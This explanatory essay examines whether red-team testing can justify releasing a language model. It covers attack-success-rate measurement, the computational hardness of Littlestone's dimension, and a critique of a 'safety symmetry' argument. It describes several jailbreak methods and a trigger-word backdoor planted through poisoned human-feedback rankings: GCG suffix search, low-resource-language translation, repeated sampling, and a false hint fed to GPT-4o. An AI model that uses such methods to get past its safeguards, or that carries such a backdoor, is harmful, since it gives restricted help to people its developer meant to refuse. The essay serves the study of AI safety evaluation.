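# Whether safety testing can justify releasing a language model when attacks cannot be predicted

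## What safety tests measure and what a release decision asks of them

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). It learns to do this from an enormous body of text, from which it also learns information its developer doesn't want it to share, such as how to build a weapon or commit fraud. Developers therefore train the model to refuse certain requests. Before release, they test whether this training works, usually by attacking the model themselves.

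*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) observes that companies and governments base highly consequential release decisions partly on safety evaluations. It reports that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. However, testers can try only a small part of what users will later try.

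A restricted request is one that the developer wants the model to refuse or answer only in a safe way. A jailbreak is an input that makes the model give a harmful answer to a restricted request, and a universal jailbreak works across many such requests. Red teaming means testing a system by having people or programs attack it.

### How a model learns to refuse, and why gaps remain

The most common training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Security practices in AI development* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) describes it in four steps. First, people write good responses to a set of prompts. Second, the developer trains the language model further on these prompts and responses, so that it begins to follow instructions. Third, people rank different responses to the same prompt, and the developer uses the rankings to train a second program, the reward model, to score responses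 that nobody has ranked. Fourth, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to score higher. If the prompts include restricted requests and the people ranking the responses prefer refusals, the language model learns to refuse.

The last step of training, which uses human feedback, could guarantee safety only if it removed every unsafe capability that the model acquired from its original training text. Spelda and Stritecky give several reasons why nobody can promise that. People's feedback is incomplete and sometimes inconsistent. The reward model may generalize incorrectly from people's rankings. A model trained on so much text can do so many things that no set of prompts covers all the harmful ones.

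Red teamers look for the gaps. When they find an input that works, the developer repeats the training with that input included, and the red teamers start again. A developer may go through this cycle several times, before and after release.

### One test from start to finish

In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested two Meta models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using the 520 requests in AdvBench, the collection that appeared most often in the 76 red-teaming papers they reviewed. One of the attacks they used was GCG, a program that automatically searches for a string of characters to add to the end of a request so that the model is less likely to refuse it. They collected one answer from each model to each altered request.

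That answer is one of many the model could have given. A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens and normally samples from them, so the same input can get a refusal one time and compliance the next. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary.

A judge then classifies the answer as harmful or not. The judge may be a list of refusal phrases, a program trained to recognise unsafe text, another language model with written instructions, or a person. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that the judge counts as successes. In the study, one author read all 1,040 GCG answers and counted 22 successes in 520 for Llama-2 (4.2%) and 26 in 520 for Llama-3 (5.0%).

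Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, put the same pipeline into symbols. An attack τ turns a request P into an altered request P′ = τ(P). The system L, with settings φ such as the temperature, returns a response R = L(P′; φ). The judge J looks at R together with the original request and returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. With n requests and one attempt at each, the attack success rate is the average of the judge's verdicts:

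ASR = (J₁ + J₂ + … + Jₙ) / n

The formula's result depends heavily on the judge, J. When Wan and colleagues ran eight automated judges on the same GCG answers, the rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. Two of the judges even gave opposite results on which model was weaker. The HarmBench classifier, a widely used research tool, gave 4.4% for Llama-2 and 1.9% for Llama-3, while OpenAI's moderation tool gave 3.5% and 7.7%. Some of the disagreement was about what counts as harm. Asked for fake news, Llama-3 produced an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. The moderation tool flagged it for violence, whereas the HarmBench classifier treated it as parody. The human count does not settle such cases conclusively either because, as Wan and colleagues acknowledge, it comes from one reader applying one written standard.

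The number of attempts matters as much as the judge. Many studies count a request as broken if any one of K attempts succeeds. Suppose each attempt has the same chance p of succeeding, independently of the others. Then the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^K

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which each attempt has a 1% chance of success, so ninety attempts have about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once, even though the model is no weaker per attempt. The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, so it doesn't cover an adaptive attacker, who changes method in response to the defence.

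An attack success rate therefore means little without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker can see, do and spend. Chouldechova and colleagues build this into a probabilistic threat model, which specifies what counts as success, the distribution of the attacker's goals, and the conditions of the attack. The measured rate then estimates a probability defined by those choices. They compare this to a clinical trial, where the survival rate among participants matters mainly for what it suggests about patients outside the trial. They argue that comparisons of attack success rates often make the same kind of mistake as comparing three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another.

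A release decision concerns people who have not yet used the model, and the testers may not have considered all of their goals. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) calls part of this problem the "threat-model coverage gap", meaning that a red team can search a given set of harms very efficiently while the set misses harms that occur in use, particularly in languages other than English and in countries outside the West. A second difficulty is that a harmful answer does not necessarily lead to harm. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), red-teaming exercises stop once harmful content appears, and reports on them rarely compare the result with what a motivated person could do using ordinary web search. So a 5% rate of harmful answers in testing may overstate the danger if the answers are useless or freely available, or understate it if the testers left out an important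 request.

### Finding a weakness and excluding one

A tester can prove that a model has a weakness by finding one input that produces a harmful answer to a restricted request. Failed attacks cannot prove that the model has no weaknesses, because no one can run enough of them to rule out every input.

A successful attack shows that a model can produce a harmful answer only if the judge was right to count it as a success. Nguyen and colleagues translated restricted requests into languages such as Zulu and Guarani, for which models have seen little text. Across three models, a judge that only looked for refusal phrases counted 96.0% of these attacks as successes. A language model that also scored how specific and convincing the answers were counted 2.7%. The researchers read 50 selected answers from one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. But once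 someone has confirmed that an answer is harmful, later refusals don't change the fact that the model produced it, however many there are.

A language model's possible inputs are finite, so a tester could in principle try them all, but in practice there are too many. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^90 ways to fill a suffix of only twenty tokens, and users may send far longer texts.

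A model that refuses a request once may still answer it when asked again. Nguyen and colleagues put 50 restricted requests to Llama-2 in plain words, without any attack, and in their main benchmark none of their three judges counted a success. They then sampled 100 answers to each request, at the default temperature of a popular program for running such models, and the stricter language-model judge found at least one success for half of the requests. The true share may well be lower, because some of the answers were incoherent or off the subject, and judging so many gives a fallible judge many more chances to err. But a tester who stopped after one round would have recorded no successes, even though the model's refusals depended partly on chance.

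Software engineers faced a version of this problem long before language models. Spelda and Stritecky take the comparison from the philosophers John Symons and Jack Horner, who point out that the number of paths through even a simple program grows exponentially, so nobody can test them all. Testers run a sample and infer the reliability of the whole program. To do this, they must assume something about how errors are distributed over the untested paths, and they cannot get that assumption from the sample. The practical consequence for language models, according to Bengio and colleagues, is that the absence of identified risks does not imply that the risks are low, and red teams with limited access or resources are especially likely to miss them.

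Failed attacks are still useful evidence. A thousand failures by skilled attackers should raise confidence more than ten failures by novices. How much more is a statistical question, and the answer depends on how the testers chose the attacks. The conclusions one can draw also depend on what the tests were meant to justify.

### Three meanings of "justify"

People who say that testing justifies a release can mean different things, and the more demanding claims are easy to confuse with the modest one.

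They may mean a guarantee that no input a user can send will produce a harmful answer to a restricted request. Only a proof or an exhaustive check could establish this, so good training is not enough. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, call a model aligned when it is "trying" to behave as its developer intends, and they stress that an aligned model may still fail to behave that way.

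Or they may mean that the probability of harm stays below a limit, under a stated threat model and over a stated period. This is closer to how engineers talk about bridges and aircraft, and it allows that some attack may succeed. Anwar and colleagues also treat safety as a matter of degree, calling a system safe to the extent that it is unlikely to contribute to unplanned, undesirable harms. They exclude intentional harm, so the risk from malicious users needs a separate estimate. A developer can present such a claim as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Test results can be part of the evidence, but the developer also needs a reason to think that future attacks will resemble the tested ones. At present, developers largely choose the limit themselves, and Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for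 validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

The modest meaning is that testing is the best procedure available, which can be true even if the tested system has many weaknesses. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, connect their case for testing to a defence of this type by the philosopher Gerhard Schurz. Schurz wanted to justify induction, the practice of drawing conclusions about the future from the past. He relies on methods that learn from the errors of all the available methods. Over a long enough run, the gap per prediction between their record and that of the best available method shrinks towards zero, which is an achievement even if that best method is not very good.

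A developer can follow the best available testing procedure and still be unable to guarantee that a model will resist attack. Imagine a developer early in 2023 who tries every attack then known to work on chatbots, retrains the model after each success, and continues until all the attacks fail. Suppose too that no other procedure available to the developer would have found more. The record would show that the developer properly carried out the best available procedure. Later that year, Andy Zou and colleagues published GCG, the automated suffix search described above, and the suffixes it found worked against many different models. If one of them works against this model, the guarantee was already false on the day of release. The record alone doesn't settle the probability of harm either, because it contains no information about how soon someone would invent a new kind of attack or what they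 would do with it.

The case also shows that the modest claim, that testing is better than every other way of checking a model, is a reason to test but doesn't settle whether to release the model. After testing, the developer could still hold the model back or give it only to users they know.

Spelda and Stritecky argue that a result from the theory of computation suggests attacks of this kind are unforeseeable in principle, and not merely because testers ran short of time or ideas. They also argue that the result hampers attackers as well as defenders, and that it could count in favour of testing and repair. Even if attacks are unforeseeable, it remains open whether testing can justify a release. A sceptic can conclude that testing has lost its point, because a list of past attacks is a poor guide to future ones. Someone on the other side will answer that trying attacks and fixing the weaknesses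 they expose is the only sensible basis for release that remains.

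## The hardness result: a learner's worst-case mistakes cannot be estimated quickly

Spelda and Stritecky rely on a result from the theory of online learning. In online learning, a program called the learner sees items one at a time and must give each item one of two labels, while an adversary chooses the items to cause mistakes. For some tasks, the number of mistakes the adversary can force is easy to work out by hand. However, Manurangsi and Rubinstein (2017) proved in *Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension* that, under a standard but unproven assumption, no fast method can even approximate this number for every task.

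### Counting the mistakes an adversary can force

*Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988) describes the setting as a series of trials. In each trial, the learner receives an item, predicts its label (0 or 1), and then finds out whether the prediction was right. Mistakes count from the first trial because there is no separate training period.

A concept is a rule that gives every item a label, and a concept class is a set of concepts. The learner knows the class but not which concept in it is true. A sequence of labelled items is realizable if at least one concept in the class agrees with all its labels. The adversary must keep the sequence realizable but may otherwise choose any items in any order.

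A learner's mistake bound for a class is the largest number of wrong predictions it makes on any realizable sequence. The Littlestone dimension is the smallest mistake bound any learner can achieve for the class, however long it computes.

For example, take seven doses of a drug, numbered from weakest to strongest, and suppose that if one dose is toxic, every stronger dose is toxic too. Toxicity may start at any of the seven doses, or none of them may be toxic, so there are eight concepts. With 1 for toxic and 0 for safe, the whole class fits in a table:

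| Dose | c1 | c2 | c3 | c4 | c5 | c6 | c7 | c8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Learning theorists call these concepts thresholds. An adversary can force any learner to make three mistakes on them. It first asks about dose 4 and contradicts whatever the learner predicts. The answer "toxic" leaves c1 to c4, and "safe" leaves c5 to c8. The adversary then asks about dose 2 or dose 6, respectively, and contradicts the learner again, which leaves two neighbouring concepts. These disagree about one dose, so asking about that dose forces the third mistake.

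The questions form a mistake tree. Dose 4 is at the root, with dose 2 on the "toxic" branch and dose 6 on the "safe" branch. Below dose 2 are doses 1 and 3, and below dose 6 are doses 5 and 7. Each of these four doses has two branches, which end in the eight concepts. In general, a mistake tree of depth d has an item at every fork and one branch for each label, and every path from root to bottom must agree with some concept in the class. The adversary walks down the tree, always taking the branch that the learner did not predict, and so forces d mistakes. Littlestone proved that his dimension equals the depth of the deepest such tree.

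A learner that predicts by majority vote never makes a fourth mistake on the eight thresholds. It keeps every concept that agrees with the labels so far and predicts the label that most of them give to the new item. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of the remaining concepts. The learner can therefore make at most log₂|C| mistakes, where |C| is the number of concepts in the class, and the dimension cannot exceed this number. For eight concepts the limit is 3. Daga and Ramu (2026), in *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?*, give the general rule that c thresholds have dimension log₂ c, rounded down.

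Take eight switches, exactly one of which turns on a light. There are again eight concepts, called singletons, one for each switch. The learner can predict "no light" every time. If it is wrong, it has found the right switch and knows all the other labels. The adversary can force that one mistake by contradicting the learner's first prediction. But no tree of depth 2 exists, because whichever switch it starts with, the "light" branch leaves only one concept, so the learner need not make another mistake. The dimension is therefore 1.

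The number of concepts in a class sets only an upper limit on its dimension. With a million concepts in each class, the thresholds would have dimension 19 and the singletons would still have dimension 1.

### The best learner needs the dimension at every step

Littlestone's Standard Optimal Algorithm achieves the smallest possible mistake bound for any finite class. Like the majority-vote learner, it keeps a list of the concepts that agree with every label so far. For each new item x, it does the following:

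1. It splits the list into the concepts that give x the label 0 and those that give x the label 1.
2. It computes Littlestone's dimension for each part.
3. It predicts the label whose part has the larger dimension.
4. It receives the true label and keeps only the part that agrees.

Suppose the current list has dimension d. If both parts also had dimension d, a new tree with x at the root and a tree of depth d under each branch would give the list dimension d + 1. So at least one part has a smaller dimension. The algorithm predicts the label for x that the other part gives, and a mistake leaves it with a list of dimension at most d − 1. After d mistakes the dimension is zero, so only one concept remains.

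Predicting the label that most of the remaining concepts give can lead to more mistakes than comparing the dimensions of the two parts. Littlestone shows this with a class of nine concepts on eight items. Five are singletons, each giving the label 1 to one of the first five items and 0 to everything else. The other four all give 0 to the first five items and 1 to item 6, and between them they cover the four ways to label items 7 and 8. If item 6 comes first, the majority-vote learner predicts 0, by five concepts to four. If the true label is 1, the adversary can force further mistakes on items 7 and 8, for a total of three. The Standard Optimal Algorithm instead predicts 1, because the five singletons have dimension 1 and the other four concepts have dimension 2. If this prediction is wrong, at most one more mistake can follow, and if it is right, at most two can, so the total is never more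 than two.

The algorithm therefore needs two new dimensions for every item, because the list keeps changing. It can compute them with a recursive rule:

Ldim(C) = 1 + max over x of min( Ldim(C₀), Ldim(C₁) )

Here C₀ is the set of concepts in C that label x as 0, and C₁ is the set that label it as 1. The maximum is over the items on which the concepts disagree, and a single concept has dimension 0. The rule takes the smaller of the two dimensions because the adversary must be able to continue whichever label the learner predicts. To apply the rule, a program must try every item, split the class by its label, and repeat this for each part. Manurangsi and Rubinstein show that such a program can decide whether the dimension is at most d in a number of steps proportional to |C| × (2|U|)^d, where |U| is the number of items. The number of steps therefore grows exponentially with d.

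A learner can avoid the computation, but may make more mistakes as a result. In *Simple online learning with consistent oracle*, Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2023) studied learners that can only obtain some concept that fits the labels so far. For a class of dimension d, their learner's mistake bound grows like 256^d. Daga and Ramu report that Kozachinskiy and Steifer also proved a lower bound of 3^d mistakes for learners restricted in this way.

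### The theorem

Manurangsi and Rubinstein consider a situation that favours whoever has to compute the dimension. The algorithm receives the class as an explicit table, with every label written out, as in the table of doses. (If it received only a circuit that computes labels on request, even deciding whether the dimension is zero would be NP-hard, that is, at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has a fast algorithm.) Let n be the size of the table. The theorem is that there is a constant ε > 0 such that, if the randomized exponential time hypothesis is true, approximating Littlestone's dimension to within a factor of 1 − ε takes time

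n^((log n)^(1 − o(1)))

An approximation within this factor is at most the true dimension and at least 1 − ε times it. The o(1) term shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent is nearly log n.

Computer scientists usually call an algorithm fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. In the theorem, the power itself grows slowly as the table gets larger, and the running time is called quasi-polynomial. If n is 1,024, n³ is about a billion, n^(log₂ n) is about 10^30, and 2^n has more than 300 digits. These figures only illustrate rates of growth, because the theorem gives no running time for any particular table.

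The randomized exponential time hypothesis is about 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for N variables satisfies every condition in a list, where a typical condition is "x or not-y or z". The hypothesis is that no algorithm can do this in 2^o(N) time, which is far less than exponential, even if it can make random choices and only has to be right two-thirds of the time. This is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, and nobody has proved either. Manurangsi and Rubinstein used the stronger assumption because the recursive method always finishes in quasi-polynomial time, since d is at most log₂|C|, and a problem with such an algorithm is very unlikely to be NP-hard.

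Moti Frances and Ami Litman showed in 1998 that the exact dimension is hard to compute. The 2017 theorem extends this only to very accurate approximations. Its proof shows that tables of dimension at least 2m are hard to distinguish from tables of dimension at most 1.999m, for a large number m. The theorem therefore rules out fast estimates that are accurate to within about 0.05%, but not fast estimates with an error of 1%.

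### How the proof works

The proof turns a 3SAT problem into a table so that anyone who could estimate the table's dimension well enough could solve the 3SAT problem. It goes through an intermediate problem called Label Cover. The input is a network with two groups of vertices, A and B, and edges between the groups. The task is to assign each vertex a symbol from a fixed alphabet. Each edge has a constraint under which the symbol at its A end determines the symbol required at its B end. The value of the network is the largest fraction of edges that any assignment can satisfy.

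Dana Moshkovitz and Ran Raz had earlier proved that a 3SAT problem can be converted into a Label Cover network of nearly the same size. If the 3SAT problem has a solution, the network has value 1. If not, the value is below a small threshold chosen in advance. Telling the two kinds of network apart is therefore about as hard as solving 3SAT.

Manurangsi and Rubinstein divide the network's vertices into r blocks, where r is a little below √N, and build a table with two kinds of item. Each assignment item represents one way to fill in a block with symbols, and the test-selection items determine which edges to check. Each concept combines a choice of edges to check with symbols that violate none of the constraints on those edges. For some large k, the table contains k copies of each assignment item and a matching number of test-selection items.

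The first half of the proof, called completeness, covers the case where some assignment satisfies every edge. The adversary can use the first rk questions to ask about the items that represent this assignment and the next rk to ask about test-selection items. Whatever the answers are, some concept agrees with them all, because the assignment passes every check. The dimension is therefore at least 2rk.

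The other half, soundness, covers networks in which no assignment satisfies more than 0.1% of the edges. Here the dimension is at most 1.999rk, with high probability over random choices made in building the table. A deeper mistake tree would have to begin with assignment items, because the concepts that label any one test-selection item 1 have dimension only about 1.001rk. Some path through the first 0.997rk levels would then fix the symbols in nearly all the blocks. Such an assignment violates so many constraints that it passes very few checks, and the remaining concepts have dimension at most about 0.754rk. The tree would need another 1.002rk levels below that point, so it cannot exist.

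The order of the questions matters because an adversary who could settle the checks first could pick a different assignment to suit each set of checks. The dimension would then be high even if no good assignment existed. The repeated items prevent this.

The quasi-polynomial time comes from the size of the blocks. Each block has roughly √N vertices, so there are roughly 2^√N ways to fill it in, and the table's size n is also roughly 2^√N. Then log n is about √N, so n^(log n) is about 2^N. An algorithm that estimated the dimension much faster than n^(log n) would solve 3SAT much faster than 2^N, contrary to the hypothesis.

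### A stronger theorem

Five years later, *Improved Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension via (Unbalanced) Biclique* (Manurangsi, 2022) ruled out much cruder estimates. Under either of two other assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the dimension to within a factor that grows more slowly than log n. A stronger theorem of this kind is hardly possible. The dimension of any class with at least two concepts lies between 1 and log₂|C|, so a program that always outputs 1 without reading the table is already within a factor of log n.

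One assumption is a stronger version of the exponential time hypothesis that also covers approximate solutions to 3SAT. The other is that no algorithm can reliably detect a large clique planted in a random network, even in somewhat more than polynomial time. A clique is a group of vertices all joined to one another. Under the ordinary exponential time hypothesis, the factor in the theorem is slightly smaller.

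This proof is also simpler. It starts with a network whose vertices are split into two groups. A biclique here consists of t vertices in the first group and 2^t in the second, with every possible edge between them. The hard problem is to distinguish networks that contain a large biclique from networks that lack even a much smaller one. To make the table, Manurangsi treats the first group as items and the second as concepts. He writes 0 for each pair without an edge and tosses a coin to choose 0 or 1 for each pair with an edge.

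If the network contains the pattern, the table contains a completely random part with t items and 2^t concepts. With probability at least two-thirds, some t/2 of these items show every possible combination of labels, so the adversary can force a mistake on each. If the network lacks the pattern, a learner can keep its mistakes below 2t. It predicts 0 while at least 2^t concepts remain. Each mistake then identifies an item that all the remaining concepts label 1, and t such items with 2^t remaining concepts would form the missing pattern. Once fewer than 2^t concepts remain, the learner switches to majority vote and makes fewer than t more mistakes.

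### What the theorems leave open

Counting the concepts in a class still gives an upper bound on its dimension. For example, a class of a million concepts has dimension at most 19. The theorems show that it is hard to determine how far below this bound the dimension lies.

Quasi-polynomial time is also far shorter than exponential time, and small dimensions can be quick to check. For a table with 1,000 items and 1,000 concepts, the recursive method needs roughly four billion steps to decide whether the dimension is at most 2, which an ordinary computer can handle. But the dimension of such a table could be as high as 9, and the same formula gives about 10^29 steps to decide whether it is at most 8, which is infeasible.

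These worst-case theorems rule out a fast algorithm that is right about every table, but a fast algorithm could still be right about most of the tables that people care about. For thresholds, it only has to count. Daga and Ramu also found an exact formula for intervals, where the toxic doses lie between a lower and an upper limit. With eight doses there are 37 such concepts, including the one on which no dose is toxic. The majority-vote limit is 5, but the formula gives a dimension of 4. They point out that the hardness results do not apply to formulas for structured families like this one. These results do not establish whether a language model's behaviour has any comparable structure.

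The theorems also do not rule out a fast learner that predicts well. According to Manurangsi, Frances and Litman proved that a fast learner with exactly the optimal mistake bound exists for every class if and only if a fast algorithm can compute the dimension exactly. But nobody has settled whether a fast learner can make at most twice the optimal number of mistakes. Manurangsi and Rubinstein observe, however, that no fast learner can give a concrete mistake bound in advance.

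The adversary faces a harder task, because no fast program can always choose the item that leads to the most mistakes if the hypothesis is true. Someone with such a program could run it for both possible labels at every step, build the whole mistake tree, and measure its depth. The tree has at most |C| endpoints, so this would take fewer than |C| runs and would give the dimension quickly, which the theorem rules out. Manurangsi and Rubinstein suggest that the mistake-bound model may therefore be too pessimistic, since it assumes an adversary who can solve intractable problems. This limit on the adversary matters for Spelda and Stritecky's claim that the hardness result hampers attackers as well as defenders.

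## The argument from hardness to testing

Spelda and Stritecky apply the hardness of Littlestone's dimension to language models in their 2025 preprint on unpredictable alignment. They conclude that this hardness "could provide a strong justification for safety procedures based on empirical testing". Their argument has five steps and a conclusion:

1. When a language model answers a restricted request, it makes a series of yes-or-no choices about tokens. Each choice that departs from the safest response it could give is a mistake.
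2. In the worst case, the number of mistakes is at least the Littlestone dimension of the class of safe responses.
3. No fast algorithm can approximate this dimension for every class, even with the whole class written out in a table.
4. People who can only send prompts and look up single tokens therefore cannot predict how many mistakes the model will make. This is equally true of responsible users and attackers.
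5. Attackers therefore cannot aim at a particular unsafe response, whereas a developer who knows the safe responses can test the model against them and repair it.
6. So testing and repair give legitimate users a safer model while attackers still cannot aim, which could justify safety procedures that rely on testing.

The paper seems to have had little public scrutiny. Spelda and Stritecky dated it 15 April 2025 and deposited it that July in the PhilSci Archive, an online philosophy of science archive. In December 2025 that was still the only version there. In May 2026 Spelda's staff page at Charles University, *Mgr. Petr Špelda, Ph.D*, listed no journal version, and there appears to be no published reply.

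### A response as a series of choices about tokens

In the preprint, the items to be labelled are the tokens in the language model's vocabulary. Each concept is a possible response, which labels a token 1 if the response contains it and 0 if not. The class can then be written as a table, like the one for drug doses, with a row for each token and a column for each response. Some columns are safe responses, which the model learned from its original training text or from safety training. For each restricted request, one of these is the safest response the model can give.

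For example, suppose a model has only five tokens: "call", "a", "locksmith", "bend" and "wire". Someone asks how to open a neighbour's front door, and the safest response is "call a locksmith". This concept labels the first three tokens 1 and the other two 0. At each step, the model has the answer so far and a candidate token, and it predicts whether the candidate belongs in the answer. If it accepts "bend" or rejects "locksmith", it makes a mistake. Over T steps, the number of mistakes is

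M = [A(Z₀, z₁) ≠ C*(z₁)] + … + [A(Z_{T−1}, z_T) ≠ C*(z_T)]

Here z_t is the candidate token at step t, Z_{t−1} is the answer before that step, A is the model's prediction, and C* gives the correct label according to the safest response. Each bracket equals 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right.

Spelda and Stritecky define the safety mistake bound as the largest value of M over all safe responses. By Littlestone's theorem, this bound is at least the dimension of the class of safe responses, and a model running the Standard Optimal Algorithm would achieve exactly that number. The theorem requires a realizable sequence, so they assume that the class contains the safest response. They consider this reasonable because safety training is meant to make the model able to produce it.

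They can treat a finished language model as a learner because it can pick up a task from the text in its prompt without any change to its internal parameters, an ability called in-context learning. The prompt and the answer so far serve as the earlier trials.

A mistake in this sense is a difference from particular words, and it need not be harmful. If a model answered the question about the door with "I won't help with that", its answer would differ from "call a locksmith" at nearly every token, but it wouldn't help a burglar.

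### What the attacker cannot compute

Proposition 1 in the preprint is that bad responses are difficult to predict because nobody can approximate the mistake bounds of safe responses in polynomial time. The proof starts from the Standard Optimal Algorithm, which needs two new dimensions for every token. A general-purpose language model has a large vocabulary, handles long texts and has many safety rules, so the table is enormous. Manurangsi and Rubinstein's theorem rules out a fast way to compute or closely approximate the mistake bound. Spelda and Stritecky, who also cite a stronger theorem by Manurangsi, infer that nobody can tell whether a response is safe until the model has generated it and someone has inspected it.

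This inference goes further than the theorem it starts from. Manurangsi and Rubinstein warned that it was not at all clear whether their results made any particular application intractable. A developer who cannot compute the worst-case number of mistakes may still correctly predict that a model will refuse nearly every plain request for a bomb recipe.

For Proposition 2, which is about attackers, Spelda and Stritecky return to Label Cover, the network-labelling problem from the hardness proof. In their version, the symbols are the model's tokens and the constraints are the building blocks of its safety rules. A safe response is a combination of tokens that satisfies the constraints. If a developer uses Manurangsi and Rubinstein's method to build the class of safe responses, an attacker who has the table cannot recover its mistake trees in polynomial time.

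According to Spelda and Stritecky, the trees would show an attacker how the safety constraints combine to produce safe responses, and so what to attack. They conclude that an attacker without the trees cannot force the model to produce unsafe responses of their choice by breaking some or all of the constraints.

Their main theorem puts the two propositions together. It applies to a model whose safe responses come from combinations of safety constraints, and to users with two kinds of access:

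- They can send prompts to the model, but cannot inspect or change its parameters.
- They can ask whether a given token belongs to a given safe response.

Any such user, whatever their intentions, will find it hard to predict how many mistakes the model will make, measured against the safe response. Spelda and Stritecky call this safety symmetry, since the prediction is equally hard for responsible and malicious users. An attacker who downloads and retrains a model, or who has read the safe responses in full, has more access than the theorem allows.

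### Why symmetry would favour the developer

Legitimate users can gain from a model even if nobody can predict its mistakes, because they need different things from it than attackers do. A legitimate user benefits from a low rate of harmful answers without knowing which prompts would cause them. An attacker has to find one of those prompts, and usually wants a specific harmful answer.

Suppose testing and retraining reduce the share of attack prompts that work from 5% to 1%, and nobody can tell which prompts make up the remaining 1%. The model is immediately safer for legitimate users, and an attacker has a fifth as many working prompts to find and still doesn't know which ones they are.

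The developer also has the safe responses, so it can compare the model's answers with them, find where they differ and retrain the model. In their earlier paper on security practices, Spelda and Stritecky argued that developers can test the trustworthiness of general-purpose models only imperfectly and cannot guarantee it. The preprint adds that imperfect tests have value because the hardness that prevents a guarantee also hampers the attacker.

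Spelda and Stritecky claim that it remains computationally hard for attackers to find answers that precisely contradict the safe ones, not that attacks become impossible. They also say the benefit depends on responsible development and on keeping the safe responses from attackers.

### The demonstration

Spelda and Stritecky illustrate the theorem by asking what we can learn from the fact that Littlestone's dimension is hard to compute. This harmless question stands in for a restricted request. They suppose that a developer restricts it because a bad answer, such as "use more resources to compute it", would waste computing power and harm the environment. The safe answer comes from Manurangsi and Rubinstein's discussion: "There is no efficient learner that can commit to a concrete mistake bound."

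They then assign a mistake bound to this answer. They split the sentence into tokens with OpenAI's tokenizer for GPT-4o, treat the tokens as a path through a mistake tree, and count 13 links in the path. Google's tokenizer for Gemini 2.0 Flash divides the sentence differently, which gives 14.

In Request 1, Spelda and Stritecky put the question to GPT-4o in a fresh conversation. They asked for a single sentence beginning with "There", named the 2017 paper as the source, and specified the section containing the answer. GPT-4o's response was that there was strong evidence that the hardness of the dimension reflects built-in barriers to understanding what can be learned online. They had expected a different sentence, but judged this one safe and counted 54 links. According to them, nobody could have identified it as safe before the model generated it.

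Next, in Request 2a, they repeated Request 1 but gave the model the answer by attaching the 2017 paper. They predicted that the reply would begin with the safe sentence and that the mistake bound would be at least 13. GPT-4o began with that sentence, then added a clause about the adversary's task being intractable, for a total of 69 links. In Request 2b, Gemini 2.0 Flash also began with the safe sentence, and its 47 links exceeded the predicted minimum of 14. The technique also worked on two models that generate intermediate reasoning before they answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro in Request 2c and OpenAI's o3-mini in Request 2d.

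Request 3 was an attack. Spelda and Stritecky asked GPT-4o the question without the paper and added a false hint that there *is* an efficient learner that can commit to a concrete mistake bound. The hint is the safe answer with "no" changed to "an". GPT-4o accepted the hint and replied that one can commit efficiently to a concrete bound without explicitly knowing the dimension. The example's rules count this answer as unsafe.

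Spelda and Stritecky present these results as indicative support and warn that the steering and the false hint may each fail on some models. The successful predictions support the theorem less than they seem to. Requests 2a to 2d show that a model will often repeat a sentence when given the document and directions to the right section, which would be just as likely if Littlestone's dimension were easy to compute.

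The figures of 13 and 14 also measure the length of one sentence, and the demonstration never counts the model's wrong choices. A class of dimension 13 needs at least 2^13 = 8,192 responses, because a complete mistake tree of that depth has 8,192 endpoints, each with its own concept. The sentence alone cannot establish that the class has that many. The prediction of "at least 13" was also certain to succeed once the predicted wording appeared, because any reply that begins with the sentence is at least as long as the sentence.

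Request 1 was the only test of unpredictability, and it produced one safe answer. To show that such answers are hard to predict, someone would have to predict the answers to many requests and do badly. Anyone who guessed that GPT-4o would answer safely when pointed to the right source would have been correct.

Request 3 is more informative, because the attacker succeeded without calculating the dimension. Spelda and Stritecky reply that this attacker knew the safe answer, so the theorem does not apply. They accept that, in practice, adversaries know some safe responses and can build simple attacks from them.

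### Poisoned training data

Safety symmetry also fails if an attacker has tampered with the training. Spelda and Stritecky discuss an attack that Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr demonstrated in 2024 against reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this attack, malicious raters rank the harmful response above the refusal when a restricted request contains a secret trigger word, which researchers call a backdoor. The model learns to refuse ordinary restricted requests but to comply with any that contain the trigger.

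The attackers chose the harmful responses, so they don't have to overcome a computational barrier to find them. Auditors who can only send prompts don't know the trigger or the poisoned responses, and in Spelda and Stritecky's model the hardness result makes both difficult to find. Hardness then protects the attack instead of the language model, and testing becomes less useful.

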